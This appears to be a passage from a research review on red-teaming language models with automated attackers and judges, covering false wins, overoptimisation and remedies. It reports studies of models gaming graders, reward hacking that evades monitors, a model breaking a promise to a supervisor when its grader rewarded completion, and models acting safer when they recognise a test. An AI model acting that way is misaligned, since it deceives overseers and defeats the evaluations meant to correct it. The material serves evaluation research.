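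Most research still does this, according to red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They said that real attacks can develop over a conversation and that their purpose can be hidden. Two had turned to evidence from outside the laboratory, one to forum discussions and the other to people's conversations with a chatbot.

Paid testers differ from ordinary users. Of Anthropic's 324 workers, 115 completed a survey, and about two-thirds of those had a college degree, twice the national share. People competing for an $8,000 prize are even less typical. Still, a human attack is something a person was willing and able to write, and a program may need rules to keep its attacks within what people would write. When training GPT-Red to draw out forbidden content, OpenAI rejected any attack that did not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

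### The strain on testers

Human red-teamers spend hours trying to produce cruel or frightening text, and then have to read it. Anthropic warned its workers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers of the attacks could preview and skip conversations, and they had a shared chat group for support. In an optional survey, reviewers reported little negative emotion, and some said informally that the work was fun, but the people who found it most upsetting may have stopped early or not answered the survey.

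*PersonaTeaming* (2026) cites protecting people from this material as one reason for interest in automation. With automation, people don't have to write the attacks, but someone still has to read at least some of the results to check the judge's verdicts. A program that reports thousands of failures could leave reviewers with more to read.

### Designs that combine the two

The simplest combination is to count a system as vulnerable if either a person or a program can break it. *Render Before Reading* does this for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal:

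worst-case success rate = pairs broken by at least one attack / all pairs.

The combined success rate can't be lower than the rate for people or programs alone, and it doesn't require them to have made equal efforts. But it tends to rise with every extra attacker and every extra hour, so comparing two systems this way is fair only if both faced the same attacks. It also doesn't show how much each side contributed. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the search alone had a rate of 69% and people alone had a rate of 100%, so the combined rate would be 100% with or without the search.

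People can also supply the ideas and have a model produce variations. With the tool in *PersonaTeaming*, a person draws on their knowledge of who might misuse the system or be harmed by it to describe an imaginary user, and a model rewrites attacks as that user might phrase them. In another method, AART, a model generates the attacks first, and people then select the relevant ones or remove those unlikely to work, according to *Building Safe GenAI Applications*. This saves effort, but people may discard strange-looking inputs that they would never have thought of themselves.

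Mulla and colleagues recommend using human creativity to find a promising approach and automation to explore it. In their data, users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used automation alone. These figures don't support the recommendation, but they don't show that mixing is worse either, because the mixed group may have faced harder challenges or turned to scripts only after failing by hand.

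The evidence supports giving people and programs different work. People can choose the harms to look for and examine the first failures. A trained attacker can then search for variations of those failures and repeat the search on each new version of the chatbot. After the developer repairs the chatbot, new human testers can attack it without being limited to the goals in the attacker's training. To measure what the trained attacker adds, researchers could give two similar groups of experts the same chatbot and number of hours, and let only one group use the attacker.

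## What happens when systems are optimised against the probe

A probe that works well in a single test can become unreliable once people use its scores to train or select models. An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to make the judge report failures that never happened. A chatbot trained on the same verdicts may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving much better. Even if no model trains on the scores, developers who compare several versions of a chatbot and keep the one that scores best may pick the version that gains most from the judge's mistakes.

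### False wins in a bank's red-teaming

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) looked for false wins in a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The system trains an attacker against guardrails, which are filters that screen users' requests and a model's answers. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker wrote 12 messages for each of four goals. For goals that required judgement, Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, gave the target's answer a compliance score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.25 counted as a break. The attacker's reward was 1 minus the compliance score. The attacker learned from how each message's reward compared with the others for the same goal, using Bullwinkel and colleagues' formula with 0.1 added to the standard deviation.

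If eleven messages earn 0.1 and the judge mistakenly gives the twelfth 0.9, the twelfth has an advantage of more than 2, while the others have about −0.2 each. A single mistake by the judge can therefore dominate what the attacker learns from the group.

Some false wins come from invalid attacks. In one task, the attacker had to write a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector would miss it. The easiest way to do this is to leave the number out or change a digit. The bank's system gave a reward only if it found the exact value in the message, but this rule can also reject successful attacks that disguise the value with unusual characters. The researchers therefore tested more flexible checks on 800 cases. An older language-model check had accepted 13.5% of the cases in which the value was missing. Jev, a commercial model that outputs decisions instead of text,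 accepted 2.5% of these and wrongly rejected 3% of the cases in which the value was present.

Other false wins occur when the target misbehaves, but not in the way the attacker was meant to elicit. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake, but the target reveals somebody's email address and phone number. A tester should report the leak, but rewarding the attacker as if it had obtained the recipe trains it towards the wrong goal.

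The researchers found 274 wins for which Opus's written reasons suggested this kind of mistake. One researcher read each goal and answer and confirmed that the target had not done what the goal required in any of the 274. Jev, acting as a second judge, rejected 223 of the wins, or 81%.

These cases show that a strong language model can award false wins, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers chose cases that looked wrong. Nobody outside the team reviewed them. Jev's 81% is also limited evidence, since a judge that rejected every win would have scored 100%. On a more general set of recorded attacks, Jev rejected about a third of the wins that Opus had credited. It was much more likely to reject the known false wins, so it probably wasn't just rejecting wins at random. But nobody checked how many of the other wins it rejected were real.

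Liu and colleagues at the bank also trained Laya, a small open model, to reproduce Opus's verdicts. Its agreement with Opus on new attacks rose from 52.7% to 92.3%. The published precision and recall imply that Opus judged only about 21% of these attacks to be breaks, so a judge that always answered "no break" would have agreed with Opus about 79% of the time. Laya's agreement was well below that baseline at first and well above it after training.

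Agreement doesn't show that either judge was right. If Opus makes the same mistake throughout the training data, a perfect imitator makes it too. The most useful next test would have been to run the trained version of Laya on the 274 false wins, but the paper gives that result only for Jev.

The study does not establish whether the attacker had learned to exploit Opus's mistakes. The researchers point out that an error by the judge is not enough to show this. They compared judges on recorded attacks and did not train another attacker with a better judge, so they don't know how much one would have changed the attacks.

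### Why most reported failures can be false

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag more acceptable answers than real failures. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot fails on 1% of 10,000 messages. A judge that detects 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers would report 90 real failures and 198 false ones.

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge reports no failure | Total |
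|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 reports, or 31%, are real failures. The reported failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If the chatbot had failed on 20% of the messages, the same judge would have reported 1,800 real failures and 160 false ones, making 92% of its reports correct. A judge can therefore do well on a test set full of harmful answers, yet most of the failures it reports can be false when it checks a well-behaved chatbot.

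Suppose an attacker earns the same reward for every report. In the first batch, 69% of the rewarded messages are false wins, and a policy gradient makes both these and the real wins more likely. If false wins are easier to repeat, their share of the results will grow. The false-alarm rate may also rise above 2%, because the attacker can shift towards messages that confuse the judge.

There is some evidence that judges get much worse on the unusual text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that when people checked the verdicts of leading language-model judges in tests of this kind, the judges were on average no better than a coin flip. The paper concludes that judge errors accounted for some of the reported success of best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of a message and succeed if any of them works. If a judge has a 2% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent,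 100 variations have an 87% chance of producing at least one false win, even against a chatbot that never fails. The audit covered particular attacks and models, so its result may not hold for every judge.

### When a chatbot trains on the judge's score

Training can also make a judge miss more failures. In another invented example, a chatbot has 100 failures and the judge detects 90 of them. The developer trains the chatbot to avoid reported failures. This removes 50 of the 90 and leaves 10 that the judge still detects, but changes the other 30 so that the judge no longer detects them.

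| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the judge detects | 90 | 10 |
| Failures the judge misses | 10 | 40 |
| All failures | 100 | 50 |

Reported failures fall by 89%, but real ones fall by only 50%, so the score exaggerates the chatbot's improvement. The judge's detection rate also drops from 90% to 20%. A developer who still assumed a rate of 90% would estimate that about 11 failures remained, when the true number was 50.

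A chatbot can learn to give bad answers that the judge misses, because they earn the same reward as repaired answers. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training that penalises cheating. An automated monitor flags attempts that scored well without solving the task properly, and the model loses reward for them. The penalty makes those forms of cheating less likely, but any form that the monitor misses is still rewarded.

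*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four environments with built-in flaws, including a misleading measure of success and a task in which the model evaluated its own work. During reinforcement learning, the models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimisation curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They mention discriminators and reward models among the learned judges it affects. They call it overoptimisation when a judge's score is pushed so far that the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse.

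Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of ratings. The researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold judge, as a stand-in for human opinion. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's replies against one of the smaller judges and checked them with the gold judge. The smaller judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell.

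They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL is the measure of drift that DeepMind's attacker used as a penalty. For choosing the best of n replies, the curve was

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the judge. A larger α means more improvement at the start, and a larger β means the improvement fades sooner. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

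For best-of-n, the drift is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is largest when choosing from about 150 replies and disappears completely only at about 24 million. Drift grows this slowly because every reply comes from the original model. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the last update produced, so the changes accumulate and the model can drift much further.

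The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it also predicted results well for up to 60,000. Larger judges with more training data gave better gold scores. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs learned almost nothing.

A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak after nearly the same amount of drift. A penalty on drift, which several of the attackers described earlier also used, did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. It worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings.

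Random error in the judge could explain part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose that a judge's score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow a normal distribution. When the score rises by one point, true quality then rises on average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so such noise can only slow the improvement, and the fall in the gold score must have another cause. A likely one is that optimisation eventually produces replies unlike any in the judge's training data, where the judge's preferences may be wrong in a consistent direction.

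The exact curves are specific to GPT-3 and a gold judge that was itself a model, but later work found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate judge. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a judge is not enough to prevent it. It is still hard to calculate in advance how much human data a judge needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect.

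### Models that learn to please the grader

A chatbot can exploit a judge's mistakes without representing the judge, by repeating whatever earned a reward. It can also learn to work out what the judge rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the judge rewards the intended behaviour.

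The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then fine-tuned two copies of each on invented memos, articles and other documents. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For the second, the researchers swapped the two preferences.

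Describing the grader's preference alone had not been enough, because a model might infer that users wanted the same thing and follow the preference to help them. Setting the grader against OpenAI's leadership removed this explanation.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts.

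| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand result for the late version is troubling for a tester. Anyone who tested only that copy would have found it kept its promise 91% of the time and might reasonably have called it honest. But the same model broke its promise in most attempts when it had learned that the grader rewarded something else.

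The team found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, adds that a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted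 far less. Redwood Research, which trained that model, also thought it had picked up the habit less strongly.

These results cover only coding tasks and unreleased versions of o3. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

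Olmo 3 may do better on safety tests because it recognises that it is being tested. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. The post cites earlier research by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that this kind of recognition makes models appear safer than they are.

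Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues have started to work out mathematically why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which the team tested on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as pleasing the grader. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

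Suppose that 1,000 training steps cover 10 kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in 100 steps, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can earn one in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn a reward in only 10 steps, and the general strategy can still earn one in all 1,000. But a chatbot trained against one fixed probe can earn a reward with the same narrow trick at every step, so it may never need to represent the grader. The excessively long replies that Chi and colleagues saw with a frozen discriminator could have come from such a trick.

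### Picking the version with the best score

Developers can overfit to a probe just by choosing between finished chatbots. Suppose they build 20 versions, all of which fail on exactly 5% of messages, and test each on its own random sample of 1,000. Chance alone will make the results differ, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The best of the 20 will have a measured failure rate of about 3.7% on average. The developers could announce that they had cut failures by a quarter, although all the versions fail equally often. If they tested the best version again on a new sample, its measured rate would be about 5%.

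Testing on new messages won't reveal a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge gives long replies higher scores, a version that writes long replies will score highest again on the second sample. Only a different judge or a person can expose the mistake. In the Stanford experiment, for example, a developer who picked the system with the highest adversarial success would have chosen random sampling, despite its incoherent replies.

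Choosing among 20 versions is weaker optimisation than thousands of training steps, but it's easy to overlook because each developer may make only a few comparisons. If many teams use the same public probe and publish only their best results, the published scores reflect much more selection than any one team did. Kannan and Vinyals worried about this, predicting that researchers would gradually find a fixed critic's weaknesses.

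### The case for optimising anyway

The attacker has to search for weaknesses, and developers have to act on the failures it finds. Some optimisation against the probe is therefore the purpose of the exercise, and it often works. Training on GPT-Red's attacks, for example, helped GPT-5.6 resist a technique that had nearly always worked on GPT-5.1. In the invented example above, half of the real failures disappeared. Even the curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton begin with a real improvement.

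The pressure to fool the judge depends on how developers use the reports. Training on the judge's score rewards every change that raises it, including changes that only hide a failure. A person who reads the reports can instead look for the failure's cause. The work of Perez and colleagues, for example, made it possible to delete an offensive joke from the training text. Deleting the joke doesn't reward the chatbot for fooling the judge, and it should also prevent versions of the joke that the judge would have missed.

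Many failures have no such simple cause, and developers will have to train on them. They can stop before real performance starts to decline, but they can't use the score from the judge they are training against to decide when, because that score keeps rising even after performance starts to fall.

### How well the remedies work

A held-out judge is one that developers use only for checking, never for training or selection. The gold judge in the 2022 experiment had this role, and its scores showed a decline that the smaller judge's score had hidden. However, the experiment defined the gold judge's scores as the truth, an advantage that no real checker has.

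A held-out judge makes mistakes too, and it helps only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the earlier example, 90 of the 288 reports were real failures. A second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm 81 of the real failures and about 4 of the false ones, so about 95% of the remaining reports would be right. If it repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, about 101 false reports would remain and only 45% of the confirmed reports would be right. A judge trained on the first judge's verdicts, as Laya was, is therefore a poor choice for the held-out judge.

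The best evidence for using a second judge comes from Bukharin and colleagues, whose attacker searched for replies on which two reward models disagreed. Human reviewers confirmed most of the attacker's successes that they checked. But a held-out judge loses its value if developers keep revising a chatbot until it passes that judge, because they are then using the judge for selection.

Human audits provide more direct evidence, although reviewers can disagree. In the simplest audit, reviewers check a random sample of the reported failures. If they checked 50 of the 288 reports, they would find about 16 real failures and estimate that roughly 31% of all the reports are real, give or take 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that most are false.

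Checking reports alone can't reveal failures the judge missed, so reviewers also need to read a sample of the answers it passed. This takes much more work. Suppose the 100 failures in the second invented example came from 10,000 tests. If reviewers read 500 of the passed answers, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one missed failure before training and an 87% chance afterward. Their estimate of the total missed would still be very rough. If they found two, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

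Reviewers can find more mistakes per hour by reading cases that look suspicious, as the bank's researchers did, but they can't treat the error rate in those cases as typical. A tester who also wants a typical rate can review a random sample too and report the two results separately. Testers can also reuse people's verdicts to check later judges, much like the known-answer tests in the Stanford study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides human-labelled examples for this purpose, and a set of test requests chosen to be easier to judge reliably.

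Retraining the judge has stronger experimental support than most remedies. Chi and colleagues found no sign of runaway growth in reply length when their discriminator kept learning. *RLAnything* (2026) trained agents on tasks such as operating a computer, and got better results when the reward model was updated alongside the agent than when the reward model stayed fixed. But a better-trained model is only indirect evidence that a judge finds more failures. In Microsoft's experiment, a discriminator that kept training on its latest errors got worse on some older kinds of reply.

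The new training labels also have to be right. If the judge supplies its own labels, retraining can reinforce its existing mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues avoided this by labelling the replies from their attacks as the worse answers. Replacing the judge also makes scores harder to compare over time. Developers can run the new judge on the old chatbot's answers to see whether a change in scores comes from the chatbot or the judge.

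Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to penalising the cheating that a monitor detects. They confine what the model learns from that cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This removed cheating that the monitors had detected and could also remove cheating that they had missed. So far the researchers have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

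Retiring used tests mainly guards against memorised answers and against selecting a model that scored well by luck. The old competition attacks all failed against GPT-5.6, so they can no longer distinguish it from a more resistant model. Old tests are still useful for checking that a repaired fault has not returned. To estimate how many failures remain, a tester needs messages that were not used in training or selection, and preferably attackers that can adapt to the new model.

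Failed measurements need separate treatment because a crash can look like a success or a refusal. In the bank's system, an empty answer or an unreadable verdict temporarily counts as full compliance, so the attacker can't earn a reward by causing these failures. The system then leaves the attempt out of training and records it separately. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper does not measure how much it improved the attacker.

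Excluding failed measurements can bias the success rate if measurements fail more often for one kind of answer. In the Hanoi study, the judge failed to classify 8 of 25 attempts to get Phi to help with recording keystrokes. Among the other 17, the success rate was 29%. If all 8 were blocks, the true rate was 20%, and if all 8 were bypasses, it was 52%. A tester can report this range along with the number of failed measurements, then have someone read the unclassified attempts.
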